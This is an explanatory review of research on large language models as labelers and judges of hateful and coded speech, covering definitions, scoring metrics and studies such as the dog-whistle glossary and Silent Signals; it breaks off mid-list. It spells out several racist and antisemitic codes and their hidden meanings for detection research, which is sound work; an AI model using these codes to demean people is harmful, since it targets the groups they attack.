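# Large language models as annotators and judges of hateful and coded content: reliability and bias

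## What coded hate speech is, and how a model's verdict on it is scored

Hate speech is speech that attacks or demeans people for a group trait such as race, religion or sexuality. Much of it is easy to recognise because it contains a slur or an open insult. Some of it is coded, which means that the ordinary sense of the words does not convey the hostile meaning, and a reader has to infer it or already know it. Social media companies receive more posts than any staff could read, and researchers who study online hatred have to sort huge collections of text before they can count anything. Both now use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for part of this sorting. Checking the results is hard because even people who know the codes well disagree about whether a particular sentence uses one.

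### Where the lines run

Hate speech has no single definition for a model to apply. The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of who they are, though the UN acknowledges that international human rights law has no universal definition. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy is narrower. It covers direct attacks on people, as opposed to concepts or institutions, and makes exceptions. For example, a post calling gay people mentally ill meets the UN's definition because it uses pejorative language about a group, but Meta allows it, citing political and religious debate about homosexuality. Whether a model is correct to flag the post therefore depends on which definition is used to score it.

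*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks down 20 definitions from research papers, platforms, official documents and chatbots, and identifies 14 building blocks. Nearly all the definitions name a target and some objectionable content, but only some mention that hate can be implicit. The paper also tests three LLMs with definitions made from different building blocks. Changing the definition changed the models' scores, though not in the same way for every model. These were small open models, far behind those current in late 2026, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The underlying problem does carry over, because even a more capable model can't guess which definition its user has in mind.

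Researchers usually divide hate speech into explicit and implicit. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines explicit hate as direct and reliant on particular keywords, and implicit hate as coded or indirect language that disparages people, such as through sarcasm, metaphor or circumlocution. Its six kinds of implicit hate are white grievance, incitement to violence, language implying inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and intimidation.

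Implicit hate is a wider category than coded hate. ElSherief and colleagues give "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" as one example of intimidation. They class it as implicit because it contains no slur and no threat of violence, but its meaning is plain, so it isn't coded. The tweet "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans", which came from a hate group, is coded. Without context, it reads as a mild joke about a company. The hostile reading depends on knowing who posted it and that this group uses "Americans" to mean white people.

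Codes also differ in what a reader needs to know to understand them. *Cracking the Code* (2025) lists six common techniques: irony, metaphor, pun, argot (in-group slang), abbreviation and idiom. They were chosen after a manual check of 200 Chinese posts and also appear in English data. A thoughtful outsider can often work out irony or metaphor from the sentence and some general knowledge, but argot and abbreviations are much harder to work out this way. An LLM with better reasoning will therefore probably do better on irony, but it probably still won't understand an unfamiliar abbreviation unless its training data or the prompt explains it.

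### Dog whistles

A dog whistle is an expression with an innocent meaning for most hearers and a second, often hostile, meaning for an in-group that shares the code. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*. They give the example of "cosmopolitan", which means "worldly" to most people but "Jewish" to some antisemites.

The speaker conveys both a message and a persona, the kind of person he presents himself as. In-group listeners combine the two and infer that a man like them, talking about "cosmopolitans", must mean Jews. Everyone else receives only the message and takes it literally. If someone objects, the speaker can use the literal meaning as a defence. He can claim he was talking about well-travelled people and truthfully add that he never mentioned Jews.

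A dispute over the word "cosmopolitan" shows how hard it can be to decide whether a term is coded. In *Senator Josh Hawley's Speech at the National Conservatism Conference* (2019), Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, set "cosmopolitan elites" against the rest of America. The Times of Israel's *Senator's speech an anti-Semitic dog whistle or poli-sci speak?* (2019) reported that critics heard an echo of "rootless cosmopolitan", a smear that Stalin popularised, and of old charges that Jews are loyal only to one another. Hawley replied that "the liberal language police have lost their minds" and that he was using the word as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum does. Yoram Hazony, who organised the conference, called it a normal term in political theory with no anti-Jewish overtone. Nussbaum declined to comment on the speech but said that people had often attached the label to Jews to imply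 disloyalty.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, took a position between these. It found "nothing outwardly anti-Semitic" in the speech, but said the phrases "cosmopolitan elites" and "money changing on Wall Street" had a history of being used to demean Jews. According to the St. Louis Jewish Light's *ADL criticizes Missouri senator for speech*, the ADL's regional director asked Hawley to consider apologising for harm to the community, "even if unintended", and said she did not think he was an antisemite.

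Mendelsohn and colleagues present the speech as a dog whistle, while Hazony would label it ordinary academic vocabulary. If it appeared in a test set, two annotators could agree on every fact and still give it opposite labels, because one cares about Hawley's intention and the other about what extremists will hear. Dog whistles are useful to speakers who mean them because they can deny it, so a speaker who doesn't mean one has no way to prove his innocence.

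The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready distinguish two types, which Mendelsohn and colleagues adopt:

- **Type I** signals only who the speaker is. A stock example is the phrase "wonder-working power" in George W. Bush's 2003 State of the Union address. Evangelical Christians could recognise a line from a hymn, and with it a fellow believer, but what the sentence asserted was the same for everyone. Symbols, emojis and an in-group's names for its own members also work this way.
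- **Type II** changes the message as well. "Cosmopolitan" belongs here, since the in-group hears a claim about Jews where others hear a claim about the well-travelled. So do policy slogans such as "law and order", and the use of George Soros's name to stand for Jews in general.

The distinction matters for scoring a model because a post with a Type I dog whistle may attack nobody. A model that flags such a post has detected something real about the speaker, but the post doesn't count as hateful under a rule that covers only direct attacks.

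### Why a word list is not enough

Searching text for a list of known dog whistles is a reasonable way to find candidates. Meta does something similar when it treats certain words, depending on local usage, as proxies for a protected group. But a list can't settle whether a given use is coded, because the same term can have either its coded or its ordinary meaning.

Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, searched Reddit and the records of the US Congress for more than 1,000 forms of known dog whistles and got about 7 million matches. At that stage they had no way to separate the coded uses from the innocent ones. For example, "soy" is on the list because some people online use it to mock liberal men as effeminate, though most people who write the word mean soybeans.

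A term can also have coded uses that the glossary doesn't list. The glossary gives "terrorist" as a code for Muslims in general, but Kruk and colleagues also found Reddit users applying it to liberals who support gay and transgender rights. Some speakers invoke the coded meaning to object to it, which Kruk and colleagues call referential speech. A keyword search can't distinguish this from the speech being criticised. For example, in 2001 Cynthia McKinney, a member of Congress, warned of concern in the Muslim world that the United States would turn its "terrorist campaign" into a war against Islam.

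Lists also go out of date, because a dog whistle stops working as one once everyone understands it. During the 1988 presidential election, an outside group supporting George H. W. Bush ran a television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man who had committed rape while on leave from prison. Critics soon denounced the advertisement as racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues traced Horton's name through speeches in Congress and found that it passed quickly from very conservative speakers to more liberal ones, after which it no longer worked as a code. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes an idealised version of this life cycle. In it, an expression's value to its users depends on its sensitivity (roughly, how many of the intended hearers catch it), its specificity (how few outsiders do) and how easily users can deny the coded meaning.

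### What goes into the model and what comes out

An LLM annotator labels texts in place of a human coder. It might mark a post as hateful or harmless, or identify the group the post attacks. An LLM judge scores the output of another model or system, such as a chatbot's answer to a hateful question. Usage is somewhat loose, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) counts annotation among a judge's tasks. Moderation models are built or tuned to flag harmful content, unlike general-purpose LLMs, which do it on request.

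The model receives a prompt in ordinary language. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends putting the task, its context and the expected answer format in a system prompt, which sets the model's overall behaviour, and the text to be labelled in a user prompt. The instructions should follow a codebook, the written rules a research team would give its human coders. A policy prompt supplies a written rule or definition along with the text. A persona prompt tells the model to judge as a certain kind of person would.

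Kruk and colleagues used a fairly typical prompt. They told the model that it was helping with content moderation, defined a dog whistle, gave it one sentence, and asked whether the sentence contained a dog whistle and, if so, which one. They required the answer in a fixed format that a program could read. A prompt for a model acting as a judge usually contains a criterion, such as safety, and one or more answers to score, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison. The model then returns a score, a ranking or a label, and sometimes an explanation.

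A model produces a label by computing a probability for every possible next piece of text and writing out a likely one. Fang and colleagues compare this to a very large logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and warn that the most likely continuation is "not necessarily the true or correct label". The model generates its explanation the same way, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the model chose the label for the reason it gives.

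To measure how often the likeliest label is the correct one, researchers need gold labels, the answers they treat as correct, usually the majority vote of human annotators. (Annotators disagree a good deal about hate speech, so the gold is softer than the name suggests.)

### Counting the errors

Suppose a human and a model read the same 1,000 posts. Each flags 100 as hateful, but only 50 posts appear on both lists.

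| | Model flags | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human flags** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **Human passes** | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Take the human's answers as the gold labels. The 50 posts that both flag are true positives, and the 850 that both pass are true negatives. The model's false positives are the 50 harmless posts that it flags. Its false negatives are the 50 hateful posts that it misses. The usual scores follow:

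- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are truly hateful: 50 out of 100, or 0.50.
- Recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flags, which here is also 50 out of 100.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), again 0.50. A model can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model wrongly flags: 50 out of 900, or 5.6%.

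A precision of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 5.6% describe the same 50 mistakes, but the precision looks worse because hateful posts are rare. If a model with the same recall and false positive rate were tested on 500 hateful and 500 harmless posts, it would flag 250 correctly and about 28 wrongly, for a precision of 0.90. Test sets often have a similarly high share of hateful posts. Half the examples in one of Kruk and colleagues' sets contained a dog whistle, and 68% of Melis and colleagues' posts were hateful. Precision on such a set can be much higher than on a platform where most posts are harmless.

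The human and the model in the table agree on 900 posts out of 1,000. This 90% raw agreement is less meaningful than it appears, because a model that never flagged anything would also reach 90%. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, explain that when positive cases are rare, agreement on the negative ones makes up most of the total.

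Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much two raters would agree by luck. Imagine that the human and the model each flag one post in ten at random. Both will flag the same post 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both will pass it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so chance alone yields 82% agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

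A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The model that never flags anything scores 0, despite its 90% accuracy.

Kappa and F1 also stay the same if the human and the model swap places in the table. (F1 equals what Vanbelle and colleagues call positive agreement.) Both scores measure how well two raters match, so a high score is only as reliable as the human labels.

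Raw agreement is hard to interpret on its own, because the same percentage can go with quite different kappas. In a worked example by Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians agree on 85% of 20 fetal heart traces, which gives a kappa of 0.69. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, and found that 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Part of the gap between the two kappas probably comes from ties, since the raw figure for MT-Bench leaves out pairs that the human raters called even.

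### Reliability, validity and bias

A model is reliable if it gives the same answer each time it gets the same question, and valid if that answer is right. Chehbouni and colleagues, drawing on measurement theory in the social sciences, link poor reliability to random error and poor validity to systematic error, which pushes results in one direction. Bias is also systematic error, and in hate speech detection the most worrying kind is error that affects some groups more than others.

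Reliability is the easiest of these to test because it only requires asking the model the same question again and comparing its answers, with no need for gold labels. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which LLM judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0 (temperature controls randomness), but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. Taking a majority vote over repeated trials helps. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 trials.

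But voting removes only the random part of the error. A model that hasn't learned the antisemitic sense of "cosmopolitan" will judge the post not hateful in all 50 trials and get a perfect reliability score. Norman and colleagues found a similar problem in two of their judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.95 or more on test–retest reliability while clearly favouring answers based on whether they came first or second in the pair. The judges were comparing general chatbot answers, not hate speech specifically, but the failure doesn't depend on the subject.

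*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test of validity. The verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and it should change when a small edit alters that quality. For coded hate, the verdict on an attack on Jews should stay the same when a writer replaces "Jews" with "cosmopolitans", and it should change if a further edit makes the sentence about people who travel a lot. Agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee that a judge meets either condition. Chen and colleagues found that programs reading only the surface form of the answers could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

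A model can be biased against one group even when its overall scores look ordinary. Suppose 100 of the 900 harmless posts in the table are by gay users who call themselves by a reclaimed slur, one that members of the insulted group now use with pride. Meta's policy allows this where the intention is clear. If 30 of the model's 50 false positives are among those posts, the false positive rate is 30% for these users and 2.5% for everyone else. The precision, recall and kappa for the whole set are unchanged.

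## Whether models know the codes: a glossary of 340 dog whistles and the search for new ones

A model can recognise a coded attack either by having learned the code in training or by working out the meaning from the surrounding text. In 2023 Mendelsohn and colleagues ran the first large test of what a model had learned, using their glossary of 340 dog whistles. They tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The test still matters because the scores depended heavily on how the question was worded, and because later researchers have kept reusing the glossary.

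### Building the glossary

Mendelsohn and colleagues gathered their terms from academic papers, news coverage, blogs and community wikis. Nearly all come from American politics. Each entry includes the term's hidden meaning, the persona it signals, an explanation from a linked source, and at least one real example with its speaker and date. For "sex-based rights", the hidden meaning is listed as "trans people threaten cis women's rights" ("cis" means not transgender). The explanation comes from a blog post by a critic of the phrase, and the example is a 2020 tweet by the novelist J. K. Rowling. People who use the phrase sincerely would presumably reject that reading, much as Hawley did with "cosmopolitan".

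The compilers acknowledge that they are outsiders to nearly all the groups whose codes they list. Insiders could confirm the meanings but have little reason to, since that would defeat the code's purpose. So the glossary mostly contains codes that journalists, academics or wiki editors had already exposed. This probably makes the test easier, because internet training data is likely to include the same exposés.

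Of the 340 terms, 193 are formal, meaning they began offline or might appear in a politician's speech, and 147 are informal terms from the internet. The largest groups are racist (76), antisemitic (73) and transphobic (73) terms, and only six terms are homophobic.

### 5,760 answers from GPT-3

Mendelsohn and colleagues had GPT-3 complete sentences such as "'cosmopolitan' secretly means". They varied whether the prompt opened with one of five definitions of a dog whistle or with none, and whether it included the word "secretly". That made 12 prompts for each of 480 terms and variants, or 5,760 answers. The first author read every answer and marked whether it contained the hidden meaning.

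| Share of answers with the hidden meaning | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| **No definition** | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| **With a definition** | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning of 80.3% of the dog whistles in response to at least one prompt. It therefore had some information about most of the codes, but often didn't produce it when asked in a different way. Prompts with Merriam-Webster's definition led to the hidden meaning in 43.8% of answers, compared with about 53% for Wikipedia's.

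GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 56.0% of answers about formal terms but only 29.4% of answers about informal ones. Newspapers and books have discussed formal terms such as "inner city" for decades. Much less has been written about the informal terms, many of which are emojis, recent jokes or arbitrary substitutes for a group's name. Including the word "secretly" in the prompt helped a lot with formal terms but hardly at all with informal ones. This suggests that GPT-3 didn't know many of the online codes, since a hint can only bring out what the model has already learned.

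The gaps between target groups were even larger:

| Kind of dog whistle | Glossary entries | Answers with the hidden meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Homophobic | 6 | 73.7% |
| Islamophobic | 16 | 65.4% |
| Racist | 76 | 53.2% |
| Antisemitic | 73 | 46.2% |
| White supremacist | 48 | 44.8% |
| Transphobic | 73 | 22.9% |

The homophobic figure rests on too few terms to mean much, but the transphobic figure doesn't have this problem. To explain it, Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's training data included less text from transphobic communities, that many of the terms are recent, and that people often put them in screen names and profiles instead of posts. Many of the transphobic terms are also emojis, so part of the gap between groups may be a gap between formal and informal terms.

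In a second experiment, GPT-3 was asked to list dog whistles and produced 153 of the 340 in the glossary. Among formal terms, it listed every Islamophobic one but only 44.8% of the transphobic ones. A platform that relied on GPT-3's knowledge of dog whistles would have protected some groups much better than others.

### What the question gives away

In the condition that scored 54.3%, GPT-3 was told what a dog whistle is, which term to consider and that the term had a secret meaning. It only had to recall that meaning, whereas a content moderator has to notice a suspicious word without being told which one it is. The score is therefore a poor guide to how often GPT-3 would have spotted the same term in an ordinary post, although the rest of a real post can also provide clues that this test left out.

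The 8.5% figure, by contrast, can understate what models know. A model that defines "cosmopolitan" as "worldly" has given a correct answer and may also know the antisemitic sense.

A more serious weakness is that every term in the test came from the glossary, so a model that invented a sinister meaning for any word placed before "secretly means" would have lost no points. Detecting this would have required asking what ordinary words such as "bicycle" secretly mean and counting how often GPT-3 made something up. Without such controls, the experiment measures something like recall but not false positives.

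Mendelsohn and colleagues did run one experiment without telling the system to look for dog whistles. They took 237 hateful sentence templates and filled the gap in each with a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. They then ran the 7,665 sentences through Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity. On average, the versions with dog whistles got lower toxicity scores than the others, whether the terms were racist, antisemitic or transphobic. This test is closer to what a platform needs to know, because the sentences were hateful by design and the system had no hint. But Perspective is a much simpler system than an LLM, and some of the filled-in templates were probably sentences that no one would write.

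GPT-4 was also tested on five real examples from the glossary and told each time that the message contained a dog whistle. It got both the term and the meaning right in two. In another, it correctly detected white supremacy but made up a false explanation.

A 2026 model would almost certainly identify far more of the 340 meanings than GPT-3 did. But a high score would be hard to interpret, because the glossary has been online since 2023 and the model could have been trained on it. DogBench, a later benchmark, reuses the glossary for a different task, testing models as judges of other models' output.

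### Working a code out from examples

Mendelsohn and colleagues left open whether a model could learn a hidden meaning only from seeing the term in use. De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, came close to testing this with the vocabulary of two extremist forums. Incels is a misogynistic forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, and Stormfront is a white supremacist one. The researchers asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to define 300 terms from each forum under each of four conditions, and experts on the groups graded its answers.

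Llama correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels terms when given only the term and a definition of in-group language, and 90.3% when given full instructions and ten posts containing the term. The posts account for only part of this gain, since the instructions also named the forum and its ideology, but adding them improved accuracy substantially over the instructions alone. Llama could evidently work out from context many terms that it couldn't define from memory.

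It did less well on Stormfront, reaching 73.5% with ten posts, and nearly all of the benefit came from the first post. De Kock and colleagues think this is because Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols. For example, "KLASP" stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", and reading more posts signed with it would not reveal what the letters stand for. Incel slang mostly signals membership, and its users make less effort to hide its meaning.

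Example posts can also mislead. "Apache" refers to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts the researchers sampled were about actual helicopters. When the models instead had to decide whether a word was in-group language, seeing posts from the forum made most of them more likely to answer yes, which raised recall and lowered precision. The best F1 scores on that task were 0.80 for Incels and 0.64 for Stormfront. The Incels score fell to 0.71 when the researchers removed words built from a few familiar parts, such as the ending "-cel".

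These were 2024 models, and newer ones can probably infer more from less context. When moderating, a platform doesn't have to judge an unfamiliar term from a single post, because it can show the model other posts that use the term. But recognising a term as in-group language doesn't establish that it's hateful, since plenty of Incels vocabulary is about things like going to the gym.

### Searching for codes that nobody has listed

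In the tasks described so far, someone had already picked out the term. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2025), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, set a harder task, in which a system has to find the terms itself. It receives a large collection of posts and a short list of "seed" dog whistles that occur in them, and has to return other dog whistles from the same collection. The seeds were a random 20% of the known dog whistles in each collection, and the system had to find the remaining 80%.

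The first of three collections contained 16,000 Reddit posts, each with a dog whistle that GPT-4 had identified. The second had about 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The third had 7 million tweets, 1 million of which contained a possible dog whistle.

Their own method, EarShot, works as follows:

1. A small language model converts every post into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Posts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
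2. For each post that contains a seed, the system looks up the post with the closest vector. The idea is that people who use one dog whistle tend to use others when making similar points.
3. In the direct version, an LLM reads these neighbouring posts and lists any dog whistles it finds. In the cheaper version, a hate speech classifier or an LLM first discards posts that seem harmless, and a keyword program then extracts the most prominent words from the rest.

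Sasse and colleagues scored the results with F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision, on the grounds that a person would have to check every suggestion:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The best results for each collection, all out of 100, were:

| Collection | Best older method, F0.5 | Best EarShot version | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
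| Reddit | 5.9 | Direct | 20.3 | 56.3 | 23.3 |
| Gab | 1.9 | Filter and keywords | 14.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Twitter | 2.5 | Filter and keywords | 10.0 | 1.5 | 4.6 |

EarShot easily beat the older methods, but it scored reasonably well only on the Reddit collection, where every post contained a dog whistle. On Twitter, it either found almost nothing or returned mostly errors. The direct version with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 found 60% of the hidden terms there, but its precision was 0.94%, so a reviewer would have to read more than 100 suggestions for each real dog whistle. Sasse and colleagues said in their 2024 preprint that this performance wasn't good enough for real-world use.

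EarShot missed emojis, terms with common ordinary uses (such as "Federal Reserve") and many recent coinages. One recent coinage it missed was "jogger", a racist code that appeared in 2020 after Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man, was shot while jogging.

These scores may be too low, because the LLMs were small open models from 2023 and 2024, and a current frontier model would surely do better. The scoring also treats a new dog whistle as an error if it isn't on the list. But the scores may also be too high, because the "emergent" dog whistles in the benchmark were known terms that the researchers had withheld, and Sasse and colleagues concede that the glossary may have been in the LLMs' training data. For Gab and Twitter, they also located the answers by matching text, so an innocent mention of a listed term counts as an occurrence.

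### Coded language that isn't hateful

The best recent evidence on frontier models comes from *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a study of coded language in general. Its dataset contains 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts. Two trained annotators marked whether each contained an indirect expression with a concealed meaning, and 44.8% did. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.85.

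The researchers then asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 to find the coded posts. Some prompts contained a taxonomy of the ways people disguise meaning, such as respelling, wordplay, euphemism and emojis. The researchers compared their own taxonomy, which has 11 classes and 33 subclasses, with four older ones and with a prompt that had none. All the prompts included the same four worked examples.

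| Model | Accuracy, no taxonomy | Accuracy, best older taxonomy | Accuracy, new taxonomy | Gain over best older (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 80.5% | 84.3% | 3.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 80.7% | 82.8% | 2.1 |

For comparison, a model that called every post uncoded would score 55.2%. The results are similar for macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for coded and uncoded posts. With the new taxonomy, macro-F1 was 0.839 for GPT-5.4, 0.830 for Sonnet and 0.822 for DeepSeek, or 4.3, 1.3 and 2.2 points higher than with the best older taxonomy.

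GPT-5.4 was slightly less accurate with two of the older taxonomies than with none. The new taxonomy helped mainly by making the models flag more posts. With it, GPT-5.4 found 77% of the coded posts, up from 60% with no taxonomy, while its precision fell from 88% to 86%. Most of the new taxonomy's advantage over the older ones came from Bluesky, where macro-F1 rose by 12.1 points, compared with 0.8 on TikTok.

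The annotators recorded whether a post was coded, but not whether it was hateful. The taxonomy's examples include "not see" for "Nazi" and a juice emoji for "Jews", but also "w33d" for cannabis and "accountant" for a sex worker. A platform therefore can't tell from an accuracy of 84% how much coded hate GPT-5.4 would catch. Firoozfar and colleagues also warn against using a detector of coded language to enforce rules automatically, partly because vulnerable people use codes to protect themselves.

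*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) is about coded language in customer reviews, a subject even further from hate. The dataset has 7,744 Chinese-language Google Maps reviews of American businesses, 900 of which contain coded language. Most of the codes depend on sound. The Chinese for "not tasty", said quickly, resembles the words for "newspaper eat", so a diner can leave a warning that the restaurant's owner won't understand. Some of the codes are just playful spellings that hide nothing.

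The prompt defined coded language and gave examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1, at 0.78, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.77 and GPT-5-mini at 0.74. The small Llama 3.1 scored only 0.46. Firoozfar and colleagues later tested their taxonomy on 800 of these reviews, about half of which were coded. It raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 71.9% to 80.7% and GPT-5.4's from 58.3% to 70.0%, but DeepSeek V4 reached only 62.9%. Models that scored about the same on English posts had very different scores on Chinese ones.

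### How knowledge of codes ages

Wan and colleagues found 184 coded expressions, 111 of which appeared only once. A few catch on because they are funny or easy to decode, but they become less secret as they spread. A model trained on public text will tend to recognize these popular codes best, and to do so only after they have spread.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60 over those years, even though its training data ran to 2023. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that models rely on older associations, for which they have seen more evidence. For example, a model may read "gammon" as ham and miss its newer use as a political insult.

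Much of the fall in F1 may be due to a smaller share of hateful posts in the sample. One of the weakest models identified no hateful posts in any year, and its scores on the harmless ones imply that the hateful share dropped from about half to under a third. If GPT-4o's recall and false positive rate had stayed at their 2017 levels, that change alone would have cut its F1 to about 0.64.

A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing pairs of sentences. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recent coinage that had the same meaning. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4% of them, and six of the 20 models did so on more than 10%. The new words were mostly ordinary ones such as "doomscrolling", so the result shows that unfamiliar vocabulary can change a model's verdict, but not how often a model would miss a new hateful code. All these models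 are now old, and a newer one will know the coinages of 2020 to 2023, but not those that appeared after its training.

Tests over longer periods need dated records of what hateful terms meant, but most hate speech datasets cover only one to four years. *HALTT* (2026) uses LLMs to help build a lexicon of English hate terms that tracks their meanings over time.

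## Telling a coded use from an ordinary one: the Silent Signals experiments

A model that has learned every code in the glossary can still misjudge a post if it confuses the insult "soy face" with an ordinary mention of soy sauce. Kruk and colleagues tested whether models can tell such uses apart. In one experiment, they gave the models only a sentence. In the other, they also told the models which word to look at and what it might secretly mean. The second method worked well enough that they used it to label 16,550 examples, which they released as the Silent Signals dataset.

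The Silent Signals experiments tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini, and Mistral's open model Mixtral. All four are now several generations old, so the problems with the test design matter more today than the ranking of the models.

### Is there a dog whistle, which words are it, and what do they mean?

The first experiment used 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. About half of the harmless sentences used a listed term innocently, and the rest contained no listed term. In the published test set, *silent signals detection*, "soy" appears only in harmless sentences, one about cheap groceries and one about the ingredients of vegan cheese.

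Each model had to decide whether a dog whistle was present, identify the words and explain their hidden meaning. Sixty-two crowd workers also took the test. The table shows F1 scores out of 100. Each model has two scores, the first without worked examples in the prompt and the second with them.

| | Is one present? | Which words? | What do they mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 64.8 | 33.6 | 29.7 |
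| GPT-3.5 | 83.1 / 76.0 | 56.3 / 61.4 | 46.7 / 53.0 |
| GPT-4 | 85.7 / 87.4 | 48.0 / 68.2 | 37.1 / 61.9 |
| Mixtral | 61.9 / 80.0 | 45.3 / 62.7 | 43.2 / 59.3 |
| Gemini | 80.0 / 88.3 | 61.5 / 76.0 | 56.0 / 73.5 |

Every score falls from left to right. It is easier to see what went wrong by converting the scores into numbers of sentences, which is possible because the paper also gives accuracy. With worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy on the first task was 86.6%, or 13.4 errors per 100 sentences. Since F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + errors), an F1 of 0.874 implies about 46 true positives. The same calculation for the other scores gives these approximate counts, with worked examples for the models:

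| | Coded sentences noticed (of 50) | Right words | Right meaning | Harmless sentences flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 31 | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 38 | 27 | 22 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 46 | 31 | 27 | 10 |
| Mixtral | 38 | 26 | 24 | 7 |
| Gemini | 50 | 39 | 37 | 13 |

GPT-4 noticed nearly all the coded sentences but could explain only about half of them. Without worked examples, it noticed 45, found the right words in about 19 and gave the right meaning for about 13. In many of the other cases, it correctly said that the sentence contained a dog whistle but misidentified it. Kruk and colleagues found that models often picked out a different provocative phrase that wasn't coded.

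This is possible because some of the coded sentences read as hostile even to someone who doesn't know the code. One calls for killing "the Googles", an online code for Black people. A model can flag that sentence because it calls for killing, without knowing who "the Googles" are. A platform that checked only the yes-or-no answers would greatly overestimate how much the model understood, and the model would probably perform worse than expected on politer posts.

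The wording of the prompt affected the results here too. GPT-3.5 gave both the right term and the right meaning in 26.4% of its answers when asked only whether a sentence contained a dog whistle, and in 51.0% when also asked to identify the dog whistle. Models did 5 to 10 points better when they had to give their reasoning, while the GPT models did 3 to 5 points worse when they had to answer in a fixed format.

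In a separate test, GPT-4 had to give a term's hidden meaning and its target, either from the term alone or with three to seven examples of its coded use. With the examples, the share of fully correct answers rose only from 61.5% to 69.2%, which looks like a change from 8 terms to 9 out of 13. De Kock and colleagues found a much larger benefit from example posts, but their terms came from extremist forums, and the model couldn't define most of them without help. GPT-4 could already define most of the terms in this test, so there was less room for improvement.

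### Whether the models beat people

Kruk and colleagues write that every model outperformed the human baseline, which is true except for Mixtral without worked examples. Its F1 on the first task was 61.9, against 64.8 for the crowd workers.

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and made 720 judgements in total. They had one advantage over the models because they could choose the term and its meaning from seven options, including "I am not sure". Their accuracy was still 49.0% at finding the terms and 47.3% at defining them, below the 50% that someone who never flagged anything would have scored on both.

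The models beat these people, but dog whistles are meant to get past people like them. A fairer comparison would be with specialist moderators or researchers who study extremist groups, which Kruk and colleagues leave to future work. The only experts involved were the two team members who wrote the gold labels, so they score 100% by construction. The models also benefited from a prompt that the researchers chose after trying five definitions and three questions on GPT-3.5.

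Fewer than five sentences were dropped because the two annotators disagreed on them, so removing these ambiguous cases can't have made the test much easier. The choice of sentences is a bigger concern. Nearly all the coded ones are the glossary's own quotations, mostly from tweets and political speeches, while the harmless ones are mainly informal online comments, so a model could sort some of them by style alone. In the published file, nearly all the coded sentences are also in quotation marks, which would be a considerable hint if the marks were included in the prompt.

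Some of the gold labels are also debatable, despite the annotators' agreement:

- A lament that American industry "lies all but dead on the altar of globalism" counts as coded antisemitism.
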